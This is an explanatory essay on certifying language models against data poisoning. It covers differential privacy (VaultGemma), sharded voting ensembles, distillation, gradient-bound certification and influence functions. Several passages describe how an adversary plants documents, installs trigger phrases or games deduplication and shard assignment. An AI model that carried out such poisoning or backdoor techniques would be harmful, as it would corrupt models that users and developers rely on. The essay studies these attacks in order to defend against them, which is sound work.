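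If the loss on any document differs by at most $B$ between any two answers, a Bayesian learner that draws one answer at random from its posterior is differentially private with $\epsilon = B$ with respect to adding or removing one document. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, describe earlier attempts to get privacy "for free" in this way and point out that the approach fails for many standard problems, including mean estimation and linear regression. In those problems, an extreme record can produce an unlimited loss.

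### Why the theorems don't yet cover language models

The most serious obstacle is dimension, the number of quantities being estimated. In Asi and colleagues' construction, the number of corrupted records that the original estimator must withstand grows in proportion to the dimension. For a model with a billion weights and $\epsilon = 2$, that is more than a billion corrupted documents, which could be a large part of the training data.

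For a language model, the construction would also require finding the smallest set of document changes that leads to each possible setting of the weights, and nobody knows how to compute that. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient algorithms for some problems, such as learning a Gaussian distribution. Their method needs a number of samples that grows roughly with the square of the dimension, while Kothari and colleagues' earlier method needed a number that grows with the eighth power. Chen and colleagues extended the approach to Bayesian estimation of Gaussian means and to linear regression, and gave evidence that no efficient algorithm can match the accuracy of the best slow one. In all of this work, the data comes from a simple distribution with a definite quantity to estimate, which isn't true of web text.

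A developer might try to avoid the problem of dimension by making one belief private at a time, since each belief is a single number. They would still have to work out the smallest number of document changes that could produce each possible value of that belief. Privacy loss would also accumulate, because every answer uses the data again. If the $\epsilon$ values are simply added, 1,000 answers at $\epsilon = 0.1$ have a combined $\epsilon$ of 100.

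Private gradient descent avoids these difficulties because it needs only clipped gradients and noise, whatever the shape of the loss. Developers can therefore use it to train language models, although the noise makes the models less accurate.

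## Language models trained under differential privacy, and what they count as one document

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, pretrained entirely with private gradient descent. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an $\epsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. A sequence can hold part of a long document or several short ones, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a whole document.

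### What the guarantee cost

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2 27B, a much larger model without privacy protection. Training took 100,000 updates with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, for a total of 53 trillion tokens. That is about four passes through the data, or 53,000 tokens per weight. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, the same computation could train a model with around 50 billion weights.

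The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
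| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2 overall. It trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which mainly tests recall of facts. This is consistent with a model learning only what many sequences repeat, but privacy may not explain the whole gap, because the two models also differ in their data and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) also uses Gemma 2 2B as a comparison with matching data, but that model has about twice as many weights as VaultGemma. A cleaner test would be to retrain VaultGemma without clipping or noise.

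### How far one sequence can move a belief

An $\epsilon$ of 2 by itself would allow one sequence to move a belief by up to 76 percentage points, but the training settings imply a much tighter limit. Google's $\epsilon$ has to cover extremely rare outcomes because its $\delta$ is only about one in ten billion. Outcomes that rare hardly affect a belief averaged over training runs.

We can estimate the tighter limit from the published settings. The data makes about 12.7 billion sequences, so each had a probability $\gamma$ of about 0.000041 of joining any given batch. The noise had a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.614$ times the clipping limit. For noise this small, the Gaussian approximation over $T$ updates is

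$$\mu = \gamma\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right)} \approx 0.047.$$

This is almost the same shift as for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. A shift of $\mu$ standard deviations can change a belief by at most $2\Phi(\mu/2) - 1$, which is 1.9 percentage points here. Google doesn't report this figure. It limits only the average over training runs, and only if an attacker can't predict which batches will include the planted sequence.

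The estimate agrees with *VaultGemma*, a blog post announcing the model, in which Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that in practice VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence. In the mill example, the model's probability for the true year would start at 0.5 percent and stay below 3 percent.

The $\delta$ is about 1.4 divided by the number of sequences, larger than the values Avella-Medina considers. A guarantee with this $\delta$ would allow a learner to copy a sequence or two outright, but private gradient descent doesn't do this, because it adds noise to every update.

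### Why private models are small

Google chose the training settings with a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training. To find one for private training, McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights to fill in hidden words, under 18 levels of noise (*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, 2025). They could predict the error well from the number of weights, the number of updates and the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the number of records in a batch.

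A larger batch reduces the effect of the noise, but a developer with a fixed amount of computation can increase the batch size only by shrinking the model or making fewer updates. The best private model is therefore much smaller than the best ordinary one, with about 100 million weights instead of 10 billion when training uses $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Google shortened VaultGemma's sequences to 1,024 tokens to leave more computation for large batches.

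Extra computation eventually stops helping unless $\epsilon$ or the number of records also grows. At $\epsilon = 4$, McKenna and colleagues predict a best possible error of 4.62 nats per hidden token with a million records and 1.23 with a billion. The first is like guessing among about 100 equally likely tokens, and the second is like guessing among three or four. With a billion records, stricter privacy adds fairly little error. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 64 to 1 raises the predicted error from 1.20 to 1.36.

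For VaultGemma, Google refined the law by estimating the best learning rate for each configuration, and its prediction was within 1 percent of the final error. Sinha and McKenna believe that research on better ways of adding noise can narrow the gap with ordinary models. That seems plausible for general skills, which a model can learn from patterns across millions of sequences, but it can't work for facts that appear in only one sequence. No training method with an $\epsilon$ of 2 and a negligible $\delta$ could raise the belief in the mill's true year from 0.5 percent to above 3.7 percent, however it adds the noise.

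Other work reduces the number of tuning runs that private training needs. Developers often tune the learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the usual rule for doing this fails in private training, because the added noise affects every direction in a weight matrix while the useful gradient lies in only a few. The paper's replacement rule worked on several kinds of network, including GPT-2, but it doesn't reduce the noise that a given guarantee requires.

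As of late 2026, VaultGemma seems to be the largest published language model pretrained entirely under differential privacy. Google described it as the largest open model of its kind only "at the time of release", but Sinha (2026) still used it as the example of private training at production scale in a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Ramesh and colleagues used it in September to study hallucination under private pretraining, and another group included it in a privacy study in November.

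### Does VaultGemma memorize its training data?

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data and found none that the model could continue from memory, even allowing for small differences. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some. If the passages were a random sample, the true rate of memorization is probably below 3 in a million.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) reports a very different result for passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly and 12.7 percent with differences of up to 10 percent. Gemma 2 2B reproduced 10.9 percent exactly and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 10.7 percent, so VaultGemma's rate was about 30 percent lower. Some of that reduction may be because VaultGemma is a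 weaker model.

Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of passage. Most passages in a large web collection appear only once, so Google's sample probably contained few that were widely copied. The guarantee limits the effect of each sequence separately, so a passage that appears in 100 sequences can affect the model through all 100.

One passage that VaultGemma completed was a cryptographic hash, a string that nobody could guess. Under the group-privacy rule, a model trained on 12 copies of such a string could reproduce it in at most 46 percent of training runs, and with 13 copies the rule sets no limit. If many web pages contain the same hash, a model can therefore learn it without violating the guarantee.

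Diwan and colleagues didn't have VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't count how often the model had processed each passage. Two of their 200 general queries returned correct personal details, but they say that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added email addresses and phone numbers to fine-tuning data and controlled how many times each appeared. Google's guarantee for VaultGemma doesn't cover fine-tuning data. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma reproduced 6.3 percent of the items that appeared 20 times and 45.8 percent of those that appeared 50 times. Clipping without noise barely changed the rate for items that appeared 50 times, and it raised that rate in another model, Gemma 3 1B.

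With private fine-tuning at $\epsilon = 5$, none of the four models reproduced any item, even at 50 copies. The combined $\epsilon$ for 50 copies is 250, which is too large to guarantee anything, so private training protected better in this test than the proof guarantees. But VaultGemma learned very little under private fine-tuning. Its accuracy on a three-way reasoning test was 32 percent, about the same as guessing, compared with 54 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma 2 2B is better evidence of protection because it still scored 74 percent.

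### One document in several sequences

A document of about 2,300 words fills three sequences, so the basic group rule gives it an $\epsilon$ of 6. Adding it could multiply a small probability by up to $e^6$, about 403, which could raise a false claim from 0.1 percent to about 40 percent. Replacing one three-sequence document with another counts as three removals and three additions, for a total $\epsilon$ of 12.

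More exact accounting gives a much tighter limit. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) describes a method that treats the number of a group's records in each batch as random, instead of assuming the worst case. For VaultGemma, the chance that any two of the three sequences ever share a batch is about 1 in 2,000. The shift for the whole document is therefore close to three times the shift for one sequence, or 0.14 standard deviations.

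VaultGemma's training data also contains repeated documents. Google gave some source collections more weight than others, and its program could sample the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most collections. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. These are the largest possible changes in a belief, in percentage points:

| Text added to the data | Sequences | Limit from $\epsilon$ alone | Estimate from the training settings |
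|---|---|---|---|
| A page that fits in one sequence | 1 | 76 | 2 |
| A document that fills three sequences | 3 | 99.5 | 6 |
| A one-sequence page, sampled seven times | 7 | Over 99.9 | 13 |
| A three-sequence document, sampled seven times | 21 | Over 99.9 | 38 |
| 100 pages of one sequence each | 100 | Over 99.9 | 98 |

By this estimate, a document that occupies at most five sequences, counting repeated copies, can't move any belief by more than 10 points. That guarantee is strong for ordinary web pages but weaker for long documents, and an adversary can choose to write a long one. Sampling good collections more often also gives their documents more influence, which may be sensible, but the published $\epsilon$ doesn't account for it.

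The estimate assumes that adding a document changes only the sequences that contain it. Packing can break this assumption. If a program joins documents end to end and cuts the text every 1,024 tokens, inserting a 300-token page shifts the text in every later sequence. A guarantee defined over the finished sequences doesn't cover those changes. A developer could start every document in a new sequence, but that wastes space on short pages. Packing documents in small, fixed groups would waste less space and confine the changes to one group.

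### Copies and paraphrases

When 40 websites carry the same news agency report, the copies count as at least 40 records under sequence-level privacy, though a Bayesian reader would count them as one because copies add no evidence. As Noor and colleagues recount, an earlier study by Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models regenerate a sequence much more often when the training data repeats it. Findings like this led developers to use deduplication, which removes repeated text before training.

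A program can remove exact copies just by comparing the texts. To find near-duplicates, it can measure how many short phrases two pages share, but the developer has to choose how much overlap makes two pages duplicates. A low threshold may delete independent accounts that quote the same record, while a high one misses lightly edited copies.

Deduplication can also let a planted page remove other pages from the data. Suppose the program links any two pages that share 80 percent of their phrases and keeps one page from each linked group. An adversary could write a page that overlaps enough with two existing pages to put them in the same group, even if they would not be linked otherwise. If the program keeps the planted page, adding one document also removes two others. A guarantee for the collection before deduplication has to count all three changes.

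Developers can create near-duplicates by using a program to paraphrase documents before training. If the program writes ten versions of a page and each counts as one record, the page's combined $\epsilon$ rises from 2 to 20. McKenna and colleagues describe treating a text and its rewritten versions as one example instead. The training program could, for example, average the gradients of all ten versions and clip the average, so that together they have no more influence than one record.

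This works only if each paraphrase comes from a single page. If a program combines five pages into a summary, the summary belongs to five records. And if the paraphrasing model was trained on the collection without differential privacy, any document may have influenced all of its output.

Paraphrasing after private training can't weaken the guarantee. *DP-OPD* (2026), a paper on training small private models, describes an earlier method in which a privately trained teacher model generates text and a student model learns from it without any further privacy steps. Even if the teacher wrote a million pages repeating a false claim, the student would have the same guarantee for the original documents.

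The student may become certain of whatever the teacher favored, but a planted page can affect the student only through the teacher, and the teacher's training already limits that effect. The guarantee would fail if the developer used the original documents again, for example by keeping only the generated pages that agree with them.

### Counting authors or sources

Deduplication can't identify 100 pages that one organization writes separately and publishes on 100 websites. By the estimate above, those pages could move a belief by up to 98 points. If the organization decides what they all say, they provide no more evidence than a single source, so a limit on the organization's influence has to treat all 100 pages as one record.

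An author-level or source-level guarantee limits the combined influence of everything one author or source contributed. The training program can combine the gradients from everything one author wrote and clip the total, or it can limit how many sequences it takes from each author. Sinha and McKenna say such a unit is better where there is a clear mapping between data and users. A company training on customer messages can use its account records for this mapping, although one person may hold several accounts.

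The web has no equivalent record. An author-level unit requires knowing who wrote each page, but many pages are anonymous and bylines are easy to invent. A source-level unit requires knowing who controls each website. Domain names are an imperfect substitute for this information, because one domain can host thousands of independent writers and one person can register 100 domains. Registration records, shared hosting and similar publication times can reveal some of the domains that one person controls, but a careful adversary can avoid leaving such evidence.

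If a developer treats independent sources as one, the model learns less than it could, but the guarantee still holds. If the developer misses a connection between two sources, the bound on the influence of whoever controls both is twice the intended $\epsilon$.

Larger units also make private training harder because there are fewer of them. In the scaling law, each contributor counts as one record, however much they wrote. Reducing the number of contributors from a billion to ten million at $\epsilon = 4$ raises the lowest possible error from 1.23 to 2.81 nats per hidden token. A source-level limit would also make 10,000 records from a national archive share the influence of a single source, even if each record describes a different mill.

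A developer could use different units for different parts of the data. Each record in a verified archive could count separately, while all pages from websites with the same known or suspected owner count together as one document. An adversary would then have a reason to get forged records into the archive, so the developer would need to know how the archive checks what it accepts.

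## Splitting the training data and taking a vote

A developer can train many models and use each document to train only one of them, rather than weakening every document's effect on a single model. Median-of-means works this way, since a false record can distort only its own group's average. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks, replacing the median with a vote.

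### Why a lead in votes is a guarantee

The method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each document to one of $S$ parts of the data, called shards.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard.
3. All the models answer each question, and the system gives the most common answer.

The rule that assigns a document to a shard may use only the document itself. For photos, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by the number of shards and took the remainder as the shard's number. For text, a program could compute a hash, a number that changes unpredictably with any edit. A rule based on a document's position in a list would fail, because inserting one document near the top would move all the later ones to other shards. Training must also be repeatable, or a model's vote might change even though its shard stayed the same. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted each shard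 and fixed the random seeds.

Adding or removing a document changes one shard, and so at most one vote. At worst, that model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then after $k$ changes

$$\text{lead} \ge n_1 - n_2 - 2k.$$

A lead of at least $2k + 1$ votes therefore shrinks to no less than 1, so the answer stays the same. The proof holds even if a planted document gives its author full control of a shard's model.

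With 20 shards and a vote of 14 to 6, the lead is 8, which certifies the answer against 3 changes. Three planted documents in three different shards could bring the vote to 11 to 9. A fourth could tie it at 10 to 10, and the answer would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. Even a unanimous vote among 20 models is certain to survive only 9 changes, because 10 could produce a tie.

Replacing a document can change two votes. The edited text has a new hash, so it usually lands in a different shard, which means one shard loses a document and another gains one. Two replacements could therefore turn a 14 to 6 vote into a 10 to 10 tie, so the certificate covers only one replacement. A developer could avoid this by assigning web pages to shards by address, so that an edited page stays in its shard. If all of a publisher's documents were also put in the same shard, the certificate would then apply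 to a number of publishers instead of a number of documents.

If a document's shard is chosen by hashing its text, a thousand identical copies all land in one shard and can change only one vote. But an adversary can spread the copies over all the shards by altering a word in each.

### Bounding a belief as well as an answer

Splitting the data also gives a direct limit on belief. Let $b_s$ be the probability that the model from shard $s$ gives to a claim, and let the system's belief be the average over all $S$ models. Adding or removing one document can change only one of these probabilities, and by no more than 1, so

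$$|b(D') - b(D)| \le \frac{1}{S}.$$

With 20 shards, adding one document can move any belief by at most 5 percentage points, and adding three can move it by at most 15. Replacing documents can move it up to twice as far. Differential privacy needs an $\epsilon$ of about 0.2 to keep every change below 10 points, while splitting the data needs ten shards and no noise.

Choosing the majority answer gives up this gradual limit. If 21 models vote 11 to 10, one document can reverse the answer. A system could keep the limit by picking one model at random to write each reply, because its chance of giving any particular reply would then be the average of the models' chances. It would also run only one model per question, but it would lose the accuracy that comes from voting. When Levine and Feizi split the CIFAR-10 photos into 50 shards, individual models were right 56 percent of the time on average,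 and the vote was right 70 percent.

### The price in accuracy

More shards allow larger certificates but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday photos (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many images someone can add or remove with the vote still provably right on half of the test set.

| Data | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes |
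|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

MNIST can be split into 3,000 shards because the 20 digits in each are enough for a good vote. CIFAR-10 is harder, and splitting it into 250 shards instead of 50 leaves only 200 photos in each, so the models disagree so much that the certificates shrink.

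The loss of accuracy from splitting the data nearly disappears if the models can share data that the adversary can't change. Levine and Feizi also considered an adversary who can change the labels of photos but not the photos themselves. Each model can then learn visual features from all the photos and use only the labels in its own shard. With 1,000 shards, the vote on CIFAR-10 was right 89 percent of the time, and at least half of its answers were provably correct even if the adversary changed 390 labels.

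### Larger certificates from the same data

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the shards overlap. For example, a program might split the data into 800 pieces and train 800 models on 16 pieces each. Each model still trains on a fiftieth of the data, as with 50 separate shards, and each document is in the training data of 16 of the 800 models.

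The gain comes from knowing which models a document can affect. If all 16 currently vote for the leading answer, a planted document could shrink the lead by 32 votes. If 4 of them already vote for the runner-up, it could shrink the lead by at most 24. The improvement is modest because the certificate must cover an adversary who picks the most damaging pieces. Overlapping shards increased the share of test images with a given certificate by at most 3 to 5 percentage points, and they require training many more models.

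A plain vote also discards information from models that voted for a losing answer. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round, in which each model votes for whichever of the top two answers it scores higher. Suppose 9 of 20 models output 1850 as the year a bridge opened, 6 output 1851, and the other 5 each output a different year. The lead of 3 certifies the answer against one change. If 4 of those 5 models score 1850 higher than 1851, the second round ends 13 to 7.

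An adversary can now attack either round. In this example, pushing 1850 out of the top two, getting another year into the top two, or tying the second round would each take at least three changes, so the certificate rises from 1 to 2. In tests, run-off voting improved on plain voting by about as much as overlapping shards did, with far less training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, training took about 3 hours, compared with 47 for the version in which each photo reached 16 models. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly, because the second round includes models that learned little about the question.

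### Is there a limit for every method?

Wang, Levine and Feizi, who developed overlapping shards, have also proposed a limit on what any defense can achieve. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), they suppose that even the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to answer a question reliably. They conjecture that with $N$ examples in total, no method can tolerate more than $N/n$ planted or removed examples, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if one example in $n$ is bad, a sample of $n$ will contain one bad example on average, so the learner can't count on enough clean evidence.

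Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. A developer can divide the data into $N/n$ shards, each just large enough to learn from, and the vote can then withstand up to about half as many changes as there are shards. With 50,000 examples and a task that takes 100 examples to learn, that means 500 shards and a certificate covering up to 249 changes.

The researchers proved the conjecture for a few simple tasks. In one, a learner must memorize unrelated answers to $m$ questions. It needs about $m$ random examples before it is likely to see the relevant one, so the limit is about $N/m$, the average number of examples per question. As with the breakdown points of robust estimators, the limit depends on the number of relevant documents rather than the size of the corpus.

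Where examples do inform each other, a better learner helps. Wang, Levine and Feizi trained on altered copies of each photo, which roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on the traffic signs without losing accuracy. The conjecture concerns an adversary who wants to change the answer to one question. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks on general accuracy, because the documents that change one answer may not affect another.

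### Voting on text

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have all the models vote on the next token, then add the winning token to every model's input and repeat.

The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it. Suppose the first three tokens of a reply have certificates of 9, 4 and 7 changes. With four changes or fewer, the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second with the same input as before, and likewise for the third. Five changes might alter the second token, and the models would then vote on the third with a different input, so its certificate of 7 would no longer apply.

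Ghitu and Wicker call a reply stable if an adversary can't change any token in it. This is stricter than most uses require, since "The mill opened in 1850" could become "It opened in 1850" without harm. They call a reply valid if an adversary can't make it include specified harmful content, such as a false year or advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

Breaking validity usually takes more changes than breaking stability. Suppose 13 of 20 models vote for one token, 7 for another and none for a harmful one. Three changes could tie the top two, so the token is stable against only two. For the harmful token to win, the adversary has to move enough votes to it to beat both of the others. Moving seven votes from the leading token leaves that token with 6 and the other two tied at 7, so the output is valid against at least six changes.

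The paper's printed general formula for validity gives the number of votes at which the harmful token ties. That equals the number of changes only if the token starts with no votes. Otherwise, the formula should subtract the token's initial votes. If the experiments didn't do so, the published validity figures could be too high.

### Results with 500 shards and with 20

In the larger experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 1B Instruct to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100. The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5 percent of the examples, which is about as high as 500 shards allow. The ensemble picked the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

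Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor (GPU) took 150 seconds per reply, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors could remove the delay but wouldn't reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made replies about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median certificate to 163. The paper doesn't report how well one model would do after fine-tuning on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting is unknown.

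The other main experiment used preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two replies. Ghitu and Wicker split a public set of such comparisons into 20 shards and tested three models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The ranges cover the three models:

| | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a stable first token, plain vote | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
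| Replies with a stable first token, run-off vote | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Average stable opening, plain vote | 6 tokens | 1–2 tokens | Under 1 token |
| Average stable opening, run-off vote | 8 tokens | 3–5 tokens | About 1 token |
| Average length before a harmful reply becomes possible | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

Eight tokens are enough for a short statement of fact but not for a paragraph. The validity figures look better partly because each covers one known harmful reply, and an adversary may want a different one.

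Ghitu and Wicker got larger numbers by certifying 100 prompts together, because an adversary who wants to spoil many replies has to spread a limited number of changes across them. On average, at least 21 tokens stayed valid even after nine changes, though this average is of little use to someone concerned about one particular question.

### When certificates understate the protection

The certificates assume that one planted document can make its shard's model give any answer. Real documents rarely have that much influence. Souly and colleagues needed 250 planted documents to install a trigger phrase in one model. If each of 20 separately pretrained models also required 250, an adversary would need about 2,750 documents to control 11 of them. With 20 shards, the best certificate covers only 9 changes. Certifying an answer against 250 documents would take at least 501 shards, all agreeing.

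According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting protects against trigger phrases as well as ordinary poisoning, if the trigger wouldn't work on models trained on clean data. Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack in which the words "What do you think?" led a model to bring up a subject such as Tesla or immigration. The attack altered about 10 percent of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered. In the worst case, it succeeded 49 percent of the time against a single model and 6 percent against an ensemble of 20.

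Some of that protection may come from weaker training. Each model in the ensemble went through 250 updates, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it may have learned less of everything, including the attack.

A more exact certificate would account for how each shard's model actually responds to changes in its data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does this using information from inside the models, but only for adversaries who change labels.

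### What the certificates leave out

All 500 tool-choosing models started from the same pretrained weights, so a single document in the pretraining data could have influenced every vote. The certificate doesn't limit that influence. The shared weights play the same role as the shared photos in Levine and Feizi's experiment with labels, except that adversaries can alter the web pages used in pretraining and couldn't alter the photos.

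Covering pretraining would require pretraining a separate model on each shard, but computation may not be the main obstacle. If VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens were split among 20 models, each would get 650 billion, enough for about 32 billion weights by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight. Training all 20 would take about as much computation as training one model of that size on all the data, though answering questions would take 20 times as much.

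Knowledge is harder to divide among the models. If each model needs 300 to 1,000 exposures to learn a fact, as small models did in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, the full training set must contain 6,000 to 20,000 exposures, spread evenly, for all 20 models to learn it. A fact stated in only one document would reach only one model, and the other 19 would outvote it.

Models vote almost unanimously when every shard contains enough information to determine the answer, or when the models hardly need their shards to answer. The tool-choosing experiment seems closer to the second case. It has 150 tools and 100 examples per shard, so if each example uses one tool, every shard lacks examples of at least 50 tools. Models that agree about a tool missing from their shards can't have learned the answer from examples of it. They probably rely on what the base model had already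 learned and on general patterns from fine-tuning.

Models trained on different shards can also agree because they say very little. A model that always refuses is very hard to poison, just like an estimator that always returns zero. In the preference experiments, Ghitu and Wicker found that the later parts of replies were more stable than the early parts. The models often fell back on stock phrases, such as an apology for being unable to help, and did so more when each shard held less data.

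A unanimous vote gets the same certificate whether the answer is right or wrong, so a large certificate does not mean that an answer is right. The tool-choosing ensemble was wrong about a third of the time.

### Can one model inherit the guarantee?

Running hundreds of models for every reply takes a lot of compute, so a developer might train a single student model on the ensemble's answers, a process called distillation. The ensemble's guarantee also holds for the student in one special case. Suppose the developer fixes a list of questions without using the training data, and every answer on the list has a certificate of at least 3. Three planted documents then can't change any of those answers. If the student's starting weights and training procedure are also fixed, it trains on the same text with or without the planted documents and ends up as the same model. All its answers are therefore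 safe against three changes to the ensemble's training data, including answers to questions that weren't on the list.

This argument fails if even one answer is uncertified. If 10 answers out of 10,000 could change, the student might train on 10 altered examples, and the vote doesn't limit their effect on the student. Dropping those 10 answers doesn't solve the problem, because the certificates also depend on the data. A planted document can lower another answer's certificate from 3 to 2, which removes that answer from the student's training set. Certifying every answer is even harder when replies are long, since the stable openings in the preference experiments averaged at most about eight tokens.

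Adding noise to the ensemble's answers can avoid this problem. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that use this noise to make an ensemble's predictions differentially private. A student model trained only on those answers would have the same guarantee, but the privacy loss grows with the number of answers, and the noise can make them less accurate.

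Distillation can also work well in practice without a proof. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on each source's data, combined the models' predictions to write new replies, and trained a fresh student on those replies. One of their rules for combining predictions gives each token the lowest probability that any model gives it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one model gives a false year a probability of 90 percent and another gives it 0.5 percent, the rule uses 0.5 percent before rescaling.

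The students kept skills that the sources had in common and mostly lost habits that came from only one source. They behaved much like the combined models but required running only one model per token. But Narang and colleagues took the students' training questions from the sources' own data, so a corrupt source could still influence a student through the questions it supplied. Their approach also assumes that more sources teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted habit.

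### Bounding every possible training run

Sosnin and colleagues' method, Abstract Gradient Training, certifies a single model without splitting the data. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight, both starting at the weight's initial value. At every update, it computes the range of gradients that each example could produce with weights inside the limits. It then widens the limits to cover the result if the adversary had altered the most damaging examples. After training, it certifies an answer if every setting of the weights inside the limits gives that answer.

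If a model has one weight and trains on batches of ten examples, with gradients clipped to between $-1$ and 1 and a step size of 0.1, replacing one example can shift the average gradient by at most 0.2, and so the weight by at most 0.02. The range of possible weights can keep widening even if later batches contain no planted examples, because the clean examples' gradients depend on the weight.

The fast version of the method also lets the adversary alter different examples for different weights, which no real adversary could do, so its limits are much wider than necessary. An exact version avoids most of the excess but takes far longer. For a ten-weight classifier trained on 128 points, one of which might be mislabeled, it cut the total width of the limits from 340 to 15 but increased the running time from 2 seconds to 54 minutes.

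Sosnin and colleagues used the fast version for their larger tests. These included a network with one hidden layer of 50 units that predicted household electricity use, the final layers of small image networks, and a movie-review classifier that took its inputs from GPT-2. In the last two cases, the limits cover only the layers trained in the experiment, not the earlier training. The limits generally loosened as networks got wider or deeper, which is a serious problem for extending the method to models with billions of weights.

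On handwritten digits, the method produced certificates against changed labels in a few seconds. Training a voting ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours, but the ensemble's guarantees were stronger in every case tested. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. If limits on the weights proved that no single document could change a shard's vote, an adversary would need at least two documents to change each vote, and the ensemble's certificates would roughly double.

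## Estimating what each document did: data attribution

Differential privacy and voting both require developers to change how they train models. Data attribution estimates how much each document contributed to a given output from an ordinary training run. Researchers usually want the leave-one-out effect, but measuring it directly for a billion documents would take a billion extra training runs, even if training involved no randomness. They estimate it from derivatives instead.

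### The influence function for trained models

Suppose training multiplies each document's error by an importance $v_i$, where 1 is normal and 0 leaves the document out. The slope of the model's output at $v_i = 1$ shows how the output responds to a tiny change in $v_i$. Extending that slope in a straight line to $v_i = 0$ estimates how removing the document would change the output.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) credits this approach to Hampel's influence function and to Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who applied it to neural networks in 2017. For a learner that has minimized its total training error, the estimated change in an output $f$ is

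$$f(\text{without document } i) - f(\text{with it}) \approx \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i.$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the document's error and $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output, both with respect to the model's weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total error, which measures how sharply the error curves around the minimum. Where the curvature is high, removing one document moves the weights very little.

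The formula assumes that training reached a minimum, that the error is smooth and curves upward in every direction, and that removing one document is a small change. Language models violate the first two assumptions. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ would have a billion billion entries, so practical methods must approximate it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) notes that influence estimates are nearly perfect for many convex problems but often match the results of retraining only weakly for neural networks.

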